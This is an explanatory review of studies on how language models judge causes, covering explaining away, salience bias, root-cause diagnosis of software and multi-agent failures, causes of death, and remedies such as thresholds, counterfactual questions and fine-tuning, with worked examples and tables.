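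*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* compared four models with the students. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than people did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did not explain away; they judged that one cause made the other more likely, and they linked the causes more strongly than people did. The models also drew on knowledge of economics, weather and society. In a causal model fitted to the answers, the two causes differed in strength by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for every language model.

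In the larger study by Dettki and colleagues, most models also correctly kept the two causes independent, and only a minority linked them as people do. This counts against the idea that models merely copy human error, though the older models in the smaller study came closer to copying it.

The models also differed from people in how far they took the story at its word. Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of answers to this formula, in which C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not:

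P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Most models had high values of m₁ and m₂ and a low value of b, so they treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and assumed that little else would produce the effect. The students thought unmentioned causes were more likely to produce it.

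Suppose one reader has m = 0.95 and b = 0.02, and another has m = 0.6 and b = 0.3. For the first reader, one cause makes the effect 95% likely and a second cause adds only 5 points. For the other, one cause makes the effect 72% likely and a second adds 17 points. The first reader therefore has much less need for a second cause.

Models may stop at one cause on AER because they treat every list of causes as a list of alternatives. Discounting other causes after finding one, known as explaining away, is correct when the causes are alternatives, such as a campfire and a power line that could each have started a fire. It is a mistake when causes work together, like a spark and a dry summer, or form a chain, because finding one is then no reason to doubt the others. None of these studies tested this explanation, which would require asking the same questions with causes that are jointly necessary.

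Dettki and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. The prompts didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the students may have interpreted the task differently rather than misunderstood it. Both causes were also one link from the effect, so the study didn't compare near and distant causes.

### What would count as salience bias

Measuring salience bias requires two causes that play the same role but differ in how dramatic they are. Such pairs are hard to find because dramatic events also tend to be abnormal, and people have a separate reason to prefer abnormal causes. A model that chooses an explosion over a slow leak might be responding to the noise and casualties, or to the rarity of explosions.

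An experiment could separate the two by varying them independently. Imagine a factory that closes because of two events, each of which was necessary:

| | Quiet | Dramatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | A routine delivery arrives late | A violent storm, of the kind that hits every month, cuts the power |
| **Rare** | A clerk types a wrong digit for the first time in years | A crane collapses onto the loading bay |

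Each story would pair two of these events and state that the factory would have stayed open if either one had not happened. The answer options would be equally long and would swap positions between versions. If models chose the storm over the late delivery and the crane over the wrong digit, their choices would depend on how dramatic an event is. If they chose only rare events, their choices would depend on how normal it is. People would need to answer the same questions, since a preference that humans share may be a habit of explanation rather than a flaw specific to models.

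None of the experiments on causal judgment above does this. Drama is not one of the six factors in *MoCa*. The stories about two causes of one effect use neutral variables, and some versions replace those with random strings. The AER analysis, the only one left, did not control for drama either.

### News coverage as a possible source

Karafyllis and colleagues suspect that the models share errors because they were trained on similar text. If so, news is a plausible source of salience bias, because newspapers favor dramatic events. In 1979 the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found that two American newspapers gave far more coverage to homicides, accidents and disasters than to diseases, which killed many more people. Language models train on a lot of news, so their training text probably mentions explosions far more often than damaged clinics.

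But frequent mention would bias a model's causal judgments only if it made the model more likely to call something a cause, and if that effect survived the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The Llama 2 experiment with invented events slightly supports the first condition, though it concerned the order of events, not how often the text mentioned them.

*MoCa* gives a reason to doubt the second step. Of two versions of GPT-3.5 with different final training, one gave more weight to broken rules, as people do, and the other gave more weight to unusual events. If later training can change which abnormal events a model treats as causes, it could also strengthen or remove a preference for dramatic ones.

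In AER, the preference for the dramatic cause may have a simpler explanation. The prompt included news documents, which could mention the deaths often enough to make them prominent without any bias from training. Researchers could check this by counting how often the documents mention each option, and by rerunning the questions with one neutral sentence of evidence for each. If the preference disappeared, it came from the documents. If it remained, the training text would be a more plausible source, and the next step would be to compare models trained with and without news.

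## Finding the root cause of real failures

When a computer system breaks, engineers want the root cause, the fault that started the causal chain, because a repair later in the chain may not last. Preferring causes close to the failure produces a wrong answer here, though it is often reasonable in conversation.

### An outage in four steps

In an invented example, an online shop's database accepts up to 50 connections at once, and each customer request uses one for a tenth of a second. At 09:00 an engineer editing a configuration file accidentally cuts the limit to 20. Twenty connections can serve 200 requests a second, enough for the morning's 120. At 12:30 the lunchtime rush brings 300 a second, so the queue grows by 100 requests every second. After 20 seconds, 2,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will take ten seconds to reach the database. Customers' browsers time out and show errors.

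```
configuration change → exhausted connections → slow service → user errors
```

| Where the diagnosis stops | What it reports | Obvious repair | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| User errors | "Pages are timing out" | None | The errors continue |
| Slow service | "The order service is overloaded" | Restart it | The errors return within a minute |
| Exhausted connections | "The database has run out of connections" | Raise the limit by hand | The shop works until the next software release restores the faulty file |
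| Configuration change | "An edit at 09:00 cut the limit from 50 to 20" | Undo the edit | The shop recovers |

All four reports are true, but only the last gives the root cause. The outage would not have happened without the lunchtime rush, but the rush happens every day, so it isn't the root cause. Someone going by timing might blame it because it began just before the errors.

The root cause comes first in the chain, so any wrong answer chosen from the chain is too near the symptom. If the chain has four events, a model guessing at random would make this error 75% of the time. To show that models prefer causes near the symptom, a study has to find more of these answers than guessing would produce, or test the same model on questions where the near cause is right.

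### Diagnosing faults in software

The best-known test of this skill is OpenRCA, which contains 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. A model gets three kinds of data: metrics (measurements such as processor load), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (records of each request's path between services). The full dataset is 68.5 gigabytes and 523 million lines. The model must name the faulty component, the time of the fault and its cause, and an answer counts as fully correct only if all three match.

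Kim, Park and colleagues ran the full benchmark with five models in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting 12.5% fully correct, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, with 3.9%. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%, though the page covers no other model and the setup may have differed.

Kim and colleagues then classified the errors in all 1,675 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial classifications, and people checked them. One run could contain several errors.

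| Error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misread what the data meant | 71.2% |
| Never examined a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% |
| Took a symptom for the root cause | 39.9% |
| Wrote analysis code that failed | 27.2% |
| Relied on only one kind of data | 26.9% |
| Looked at the wrong period | 23.3% |

Mistaking a symptom for the cause was common, but misreading data and searching too little were more common. The symptom category is broader than a preference for near causes, because it includes runs in which the model accepted the first anomaly it found and did not trace it further back. Which anomaly the model finds first depends on where it starts looking, so the error may be closer to stopping early than to favouring the end of the causal chain.

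Kim and colleagues attribute the errors to the software around the models, because all five models shared it and made the same errors at high rates. As on AER, we can't tell from this agreement whether the setup or the models caused the errors, because the models shared the same setup.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) shows how a diagnostic system's setup can make it appear to prefer nearby causes. In one case, a shop's inventory service stopped receiving requests but reported no errors. The cart service, which depended on it, reported many errors and logged that inventory had refused its connection. Two published diagnostic systems identified the cart service as the root cause. One followed a fixed procedure that never opened the logs. The other examined only the calls that each service received, so it could not detect that inventory had stopped receiving them. A model that wrote its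 own database queries traced the refused connections to the root cause.

### Diagnosis without the search

Models often fail to find the root cause even when they don't have to search the raw data themselves. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* gave six open models short alerts condensed from the raw data and a map of how the components depended on one another. In a system with 24 components and machines, the best models located the fault on their first attempt 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a system of 60, taken from OpenRCA, the best score was 11%, compared with 2% for guessing.

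So these models also struggled to reason from evidence they were given. The largest was Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest even when the study appeared in January 2026. Automatic filters produced the alerts and may have dropped something important.

The researchers listed 16 reasoning failures, including blaming the component that reported a symptom, but runs with that failure were slightly more likely to be correct. Each model had to offer three hypotheses, and a run counted as correct if any of them was right, so a model could make this mistake in its second hypothesis after getting the first one right. Settling early on one explanation was among the clearest warning signs, and correct answers were at least 45% less common in runs where a model did that.

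*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which analysed 5,000 runs, describes two failures other than a preference for near causes. In unsuccessful investigations, models more often than in successful ones strayed to parts of the system that the fault had not affected, or found the decisive evidence but did not use it.

The same study found that correct answers often came with causal chains that were missing links between the affected services. In the shop example, a model could name the configuration change as the cause because outages often follow such changes, without identifying the exhausted connections. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that named the right component and the right cause but scored zero for evidence.

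Most older datasets record only the root cause, so they can't be used to check whether a correct answer is grounded in the evidence. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also label each step from the fault to the symptom, which they can work out because the faults were introduced deliberately. According to *DataTrace* (2026), Fang and colleagues found that a large share of correct answers had no grounding in the evidence.

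*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) tries to separate bad reasoning from missing evidence. After a model fails on OpenRCA, a second agent receives the right answer and looks for a chain of evidence in the data that leads to it. The failure counts as a reasoning gap if the necessary signal was there, and as ambiguous data if no source contains it. The method probably overstates reasoning gaps, because a relevant signal is easier to spot when you already know what it points to.

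### Which step ruined the run

Language models increasingly work as agents that take actions such as searching the web or running code, and several agents may share a task. When the task fails, a developer needs to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this diagnosis on 184 failed runs. The right answer is the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

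The original results were poor, with 25.5% of steps correct on the shorter runs, which average 9 steps, and 8.8% on the longer ones, which average 29. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Model | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs | Right agent, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
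| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so one longer run changes a score by 3.6 points and the ranking of the models means little. The gap between accuracy on the agent and accuracy on the step is more informative. In longer runs, Claude Opus 5 usually identified the agent that made the mistake but seldom the step where it happened.

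Zheng and colleagues also examined seven small open models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while reading) to pick out the faulty step. On the shorter runs, the classifier found the step 37% to 48% of the time, while the models' own answers were right at most 24% of the time. The team concludes that the models encode the faulty step internally but don't report it. However, the classifier learned from labelled failures, so it may have partly learned where the labels tend to fall.

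*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 real failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. Later agents copied the figure and checked the plan, and one check corrected a different part of the budget, but the mistake remained. The root cause is step 73, where the mistake first appeared.

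On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step between 13% and 30% of the time, depending on the method. Human annotators found the task hard too. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but many runs evidently have no single step that is obviously the right one.

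These runs give some evidence against the idea that models mainly blame late events. If they did, they should do worse when the mistake lies further from the end. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent decline with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model they used for the full set. On two of the five sources, though, all six methods did worse on the runs with the most text than on those with the least, which looks more like difficulty searching through long runs.

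### Too late or too early

The clearest count of late answers comes from an older model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. *AgentTrace* (2026) tested it on finding the root cause of failures in multi-agent systems and sorted its 173 mistakes. In 47.4% of them, GPT-4 named the later step where the error became visible instead of the step where it began. A random wrong guess in a ten-step run would hit that later step about 11% of the time, so GPT-4 probably tended to pick it. The prompt explicitly asked for the root cause, so the instructions can't explain this tendency, though they might on AER.

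*StepFinder* (2026) reports a similar tendency in trained classifiers that judge each step by itself, and corrects for it by giving earlier steps a small bonus.

Training can also create this tendency. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some step and inserting an error there. The cause of each failure is therefore known exactly, but inserting the error leaves detectable patterns. In runs from one of its agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stops at the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

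Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained two small Qwen models on those runs, and both became nearly perfect. When they filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points. In every answer that became wrong, the models chose a step after the true error, mostly towards the end of the run. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, without this training, lost only 4 and 9 points, and none of their 361 correct answers moved to the last step.

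Whether blaming a late step is wrong can also depend on how the root cause is labeled. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that always naming the last step as the cause was right 67% to 96% of the time on its data. The agents served simulated airline and shop customers, and most failed by giving up, which happens at the end almost by definition. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to look for a step that had put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66. On those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance.

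So when GPT-4 and models trained on labelled failures misidentified the root cause, they placed it too late. The accuracy figures above don't show whether wrong answers from 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are too early or too late.

### Causes of death

For decades, death certificates have separated the immediate cause of death from the underlying cause. The immediate cause is the final condition that killed the patient, such as respiratory failure. *Diagnostic Performance of a Large Language Model* explains that the underlying cause is the disease that began the chain, such as lung cancer. Doctors list the chain from the immediate cause back to the underlying one, and death statistics count the underlying cause.

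The near cause is the right answer to one of the two questions, which allows a comparison that software tests don't. *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus* tested two 2024 models on both questions, using the records of 100 patients and three prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Underlying cause right | Immediate cause right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 78% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 72% | 58% |
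| GPT-4o | 3 | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 72% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 56% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 75% | 63% |

In five of the six comparisons, the models did better on the distal cause than on the immediate cause. The distal cause was probably easier to identify, because it was cancer for 61 of the 100 patients and their medical histories would usually have mentioned it. For the immediate cause, the models often had to choose between respiratory failure, heart failure and multiple organ failure, which can occur together. When the models could give three answers, the gap almost disappeared for GPT-4o.

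The models could name a distal cause when asked for one, but the result doesn't show which cause they would give if simply asked why the patient died. That question is closer to AER's and to what most users ask.

Trained systems have a different problem with death certificates. In Korea, officials convert the doctor's words into standard codes, choose a tentative underlying cause by international rules, and then revise it using administrative records. *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea* reports that a trained model matched the tentative cause 95.35% of the time but the final one only 62.65%. The administrative records are not part of the certificate, so much of the drop probably comes from missing evidence rather than from stopping too early in the causal chain.

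## What reduces these errors

Models that explain events both leave out real causes and accept false ones. Most remedies change how readily a model accepts something as a cause, so reducing one mistake tends to increase the other. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring both recall and precision. Recall, or completeness, is the share of the real causes that a model names, and precision is the share of the causes it names that are real. If an event has four causes and a model gives three answers, two of them right, its recall is 50% and its precision is 67%.

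### Caution and the AER marks

A strict system that judges each AER option separately might accept 70% of the right options and 2% of the wrong ones, while a looser one might accept 90% and 15%.

If a system accepts a share r of the right options and a share f of the wrong ones, its expected score on a question with one right option is r(1 − f)³, because it has to accept that option and reject three others. With two right options, it accepts both with probability r² and only one, for half marks, with probability 2r(1 − r). These contribute r² + r(1 − r) = r, and the system also has to reject the two wrong options, so its expected score is r(1 − f)².

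| Right options out of four | Cautious system | Generous system |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Three | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The cautious system scores higher than the generous one except when three options are correct, although it misses three times as many causes. When two options are correct, it names both only 49% of the time, compared with 81% for the generous system.

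Terao and Tachioka, the AER runners-up, judged each option in increasingly strict rounds and measured its surprisal, which is how improbable its wording is, word by word, according to a language model. A program that combines many small decision trees then used these measurements to make a final choice designed to avoid false positives.

The system scored 0.91, but a system that always named just one correct cause would score at least as high. The result is therefore good evidence that the system avoids false causes, but not that it finds a second correct cause when there is one. Zhou and colleagues likewise concluded that, under scoring this strict, filtering out doubtful choices works better than trying to recover missed causes.

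Karafyllis and colleagues combined three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that accepting every option chosen in any run scored lower than a majority vote. The gap was 1.8 points on the development questions and 3.3 points (0.869 against 0.902) on the test questions. The test questions have fewer correct options, which may explain the larger gap, but the test runs also used extended thinking.

Other uses call for a different threshold. If accepting a false cause loses F and missing a real one loses M, a system should accept an option when its probability of being right is above F/(F + M). On AER, a system already sure of one right option loses a full mark by adding a false one and half a mark by missing a real one, which gives the two-thirds threshold calculated earlier. If an engineer instead loses one hour by checking a false lead and four hours by overlooking a real cause, the threshold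 falls to one fifth. An option with an even chance of being right then belongs on the engineer's list, but a system tuned for AER would leave it out.

### Different questions

The second prompt from Karafyllis and colleagues, for which they report no score, combines several remedies. Its necessity test addresses the preference for near causes, and its instruction to reconsider the remaining options addresses stopping at a single cause. No instruction directly addresses dramatic causes, though reconsidering the other options might help there too. The prompt also warns about wrong extra options, which pushes the model back towards caution, so a score for the whole prompt would not have shown the effect of each instruction.

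The necessity test counts too many things as causes, since the fire needed oxygen as well as a spark. One way to reduce this problem is to ask for two lists, one of the events that triggered the outcome and one of the conditions that made it possible, so that a reader can ignore the oxygen and keep the spark. The revised prompt distinguishes triggers from enabling conditions, but AER requires a single set of letters, so the answer doesn't show which is which.

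Another approach is to have the model judge each option separately, so that no option competes with another. When a model sees four options together, a strong one may make it discount the others, as if they were rival explanations. *Evidence Guided Abductive Scoring with Option Conditioned Retrieval and Constrained LLM Evaluation* (Ayandosu and Aryal, 2026) describes a system that gathers the passages most relevant to each option and has a model score the option from those passages only.

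Judging options separately is evidently not enough by itself. On the leaderboard from Cao and colleagues, the team from Howard University, where Ayandosu and Aryal work, scored 0.53, while Terao and Tachioka's system, which does the same, scored 0.91. A system that judges options separately needs another rule for "None of the others are correct causes", which cannot be judged on its own. Passages chosen for one option may also omit the step that connects it to the event.

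### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

The best measurement of something like a necessity test comes from *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs of events from news stories. Earlier researchers had marked the events and the causal links between them.

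For each pair, they asked a model two questions. One was which event came first and whether it caused the other. The other told the model to assume that the earlier event had not happened, keep everything it did not affect unchanged, and decide whether the later event would still have occurred. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-14B each answered both questions five times. The method then takes a difference:

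ΔP = P₁ − P₂

P₁ is the share of the ten answers to the first question that support the earlier event having caused the later one, and P₂ is the share that say the later event would have happened anyway. If eight of ten answers say that a murder charge led to a man's detention and three of ten say that he would have been detained regardless, ΔP is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Any value above zero counts as causal. The formula resembles the one for judging medicines, but uses a model's repeated answers instead of patient counts.

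Zhao and colleagues say their method avoids asking models directly whether one event caused another. Their first question nearly does this, so the second question is what the method really adds.

One prompt is based on a definition of actual causes by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, but it omits the part that handles backup causes. Suppose a spark from a power line burned some grass that a camper would otherwise have lit an hour later. There would still have been a fire without the spark, so a model following the prompt should conclude that the spark was not a cause. Halpern and Pearl avoid this by also holding fixed the fact that the camper lit nothing, in which case there would have been no fire without the spark.

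Zhao and colleagues report each system's overall accuracy and the gap between its accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs. Because the two kinds are equally common, those figures give the share of each that a system accepted:

| Texts | System | Accepted causal pairs | Accepted non-causal pairs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 words | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 32% | 1.1 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 44% | 10% | 1.2 |
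| | Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 11% | 1.0 |
| | Two-question method | 70% | 23% | 1.3 |
| 600 to 1,000 words | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88% | 59% | 0.9 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 70% | 36% | 0.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 23% | 1.1 |
| | Two-question method | 81% | 39% | 1.2 |

The last column gives d′, a measure from psychology that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It converts the two percentages into positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. A system that cannot tell causes from non-causes has a d′ of 0, and saying yes more or less readily leaves d′ about the same.

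On short texts, the two-question method improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding nearly as many causes and accepting fewer false ones. On long texts, it did about as well as Qwen2.5-14B alone. It accepted more real causes but also more false ones, and its overall accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 71.3% for Qwen.

The method averaged 72.5% across all text lengths, compared with 69.1% for a simple majority vote between the two models, so the second question helps beyond the use of two models. However, the method needs 20 answers for each pair of events, or 900 answers for the 45 pairs in a ten-event story.

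### Supplying general knowledge

Chi and colleagues tried to make models rely less on remembered causes with a method called G²-Reasoner. It searches a small collection of general-knowledge statements (about 16 megabytes) for facts related to the question, adds them to the prompt, and instructs the model to stay focused on finding the right causal relationship.

The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to direct answers, in percentage points, over the three older tests and the easy and hard versions of CausalProbe.

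| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Retrieved facts only | G²-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.9 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.9 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.6 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The paper's results section reports that the method did not significantly outperform the alternatives, although the abstract says it "significantly enhances" causal reasoning. The weakest model improved the most, and the strongest did not improve at all. The largest single gain, 6.1 points for Llama 2 on the COPA test, was almost the same as the 6.0 points from step-by-step prompting alone.

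Retrieved facts alone did not help on average, so most of the small benefit probably came from the instruction. Chi and colleagues blame the small size of the collection and expect a larger one, such as Wikipedia, to do much better, but they lacked the resources to rerun all the experiments with one. They also tested the method only on questions with one right answer. The method may help a model recognise an unfamiliar cause, but the experiment does not show whether it would stop a model from leaving causes out.

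Another remedy is to answer from a causal chain that the model has already extracted, instead of from the story. As described earlier, this helped when stories contradicted common knowledge, but only if the fixed rule, not the model, gave the final answer.

### Thinking for longer

In the table of event pairs, asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason step by step changed its answers a lot but barely changed d′. On short texts, the model accepted far fewer false causes but missed far more real ones. Qwen2.5-14B, which already missed many causes, missed even more. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.5 points for both models in all three parts of the experiment.

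Reasoning does not always make models cautious. On short texts, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning by design, accepted about 83% of the causal pairs and 47% of the non-causal ones. Its d′ was about 1.0, close to that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it accepted pairs more readily than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was not much better at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones.

Results on AER are mixed. Extended thinking raised scores by 1.3 to 6.5 points in Karafyllis and colleagues' three comparisons, but because the scoring rewards caution, a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model found more causes. Step-by-step prompting lowered some teams' scores, though Cao and colleagues don't say which teams or by how much.

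The amount of reasoning varies widely between these studies. Chi and colleagues limited step-by-step answers to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which leaves little space to compare several causes. That could explain why the step-by-step prompt seldom helped in their tests. On one test, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 85.7% to 76.7% with the prompt. Current reasoning models write far more before answering.

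Longer reasoning is most useful when a model has to calculate or ignore a distraction. Reasoning models did much better than GPT-4 at inferring causes from correlations, and Dettki and colleagues found that written reasoning made many models less likely to be misled by irrelevant sentences. Written reasoning also strengthened explaining away in many models, meaning that learning one cause was present lowered their belief in another cause by more. If models treat causes that work together as alternatives, more reasoning could therefore make them more confident in dismissing the second cause.

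### Training on causal questions

Several AER teams trained a model on the competition's questions. According to Cao and colleagues, the CausalMinds team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on copies of the questions with the options in different orders. Shuffling gives the model many more examples, since four options can appear in 24 orders, and stops it from associating an answer with a letter. CausalMinds scored 0.88 and reported that this simple training beat more complicated systems of prompts and checks.

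HCMUS_RepeatedGames scored 0.90 by combining document search with a 32-billion-parameter model trained using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model of that size with LoRA but scored 0.802, so model size and training method alone don't determine the score.

Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *KDW at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, used a large model to teach a smaller one, with evidence arranged as a graph of entities and their relationships. Their system also scored 0.88. Zou and colleagues scored 0.76 using an 8-billion-parameter model without additional training, which answered in several assigned roles and took a majority vote.

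The test topics were new, so these scores reflect more than memory of particular events. But training could teach a model the organisers' conventions without improving its causal reasoning, as probably happened with the small DeBERTa model described earlier. The training data has several right options in 42.7% of questions, more than twice the share in the test, so a model that learned how often to choose several options would have done so too often on the test.

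Training can also reduce invented causes. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, fine-tuned models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on written examples of reasoning about pairs of events. The models invented fewer causal links, including on other datasets and with misleading prompts. Their average accuracy also rose, so they had not simply learned to deny causal links. Explicit causal statements had that effect on Llama 2 in the experiment with invented events.

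Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, remains the most common way to train models for this kind of task. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on finding the best explanation, says this method typically works well on questions similar to the training data. A few researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. One system in the survey rewards explanations for how well they reconstruct the observed facts. In principle, this could discourage a model from stopping at one cause that accounts for only some of the facts.

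The clearest comparison of the two approaches is *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025). RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program can check whether the final answer is right. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on probability questions about causal graphs. The questions came at three levels, which the wildfire can illustrate:

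- Association: if a fire has broken out, how likely is it that the summer was dry?
- Intervention: if the company maintained every line, how likely would an evacuation be?
- Counterfactual: the town evacuated this year, but would it have done so if the company had maintained the line?

Reinforcement learning generalized better than supervised training, both to new questions at the same level and to questions at other levels, but only for certain combinations of model size and training level. The advantage depended on how well the model could reason before reinforcement learning. Models that already reasoned well learned to handle unknown events more efficiently and made fewer mistakes in intermediate calculations, with the largest gains on complicated graphs.

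For example, a model may need to calculate how likely a spark is to start a fire when nobody recorded the weather. If 90% of summers are dry, and a spark always starts a fire in a dry summer and never in a wet one, the probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A model that is better at this kind of calculation should be better at following a causal graph when it has one. Explaining a news event also requires deciding which events belong in the graph, and the experiment did not train that skill.

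### A fair test of a remedy

A single score can rank two systems in the wrong order for a particular user. On questions with two right and two wrong options, the cautious system from earlier has a completeness of 70% and a precision of 97%, while the generous one has 90% and 86%. AER ranks the cautious system higher, but an engineer who can quickly check false leads would choose the generous one. Researchers should report completeness and precision separately.

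Researchers should also compare each remedy with simply changing the threshold. They could have the untreated model give a probability for every option, then vary the cut-off and record the share of true causes it finds at each level of precision. A remedy has improved the model's judgment only if the model finds more true causes at the same precision. By that standard, step-by-step prompting did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo on event pairs, although it cut false causes by more than two thirds on short texts.

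The comparison should also account for compute. A method that uses 20 answers per question needs to beat a vote among 20 ordinary answers, not just a single ordinary answer.

Finally, the remedy should work on more than one dataset without being adjusted for each. AER's test questions mostly have one right option, which favours caution, whereas questions in the third version of CausalProbe have one to four, which penalises omissions more heavily. Half of the event pairs from Zhao and colleagues are non-causal, which exposes a model that labels every pair causal. The datasets should also differ in how they treat enabling conditions, because a model that has only learned one team's convention could appear to reason about causes.
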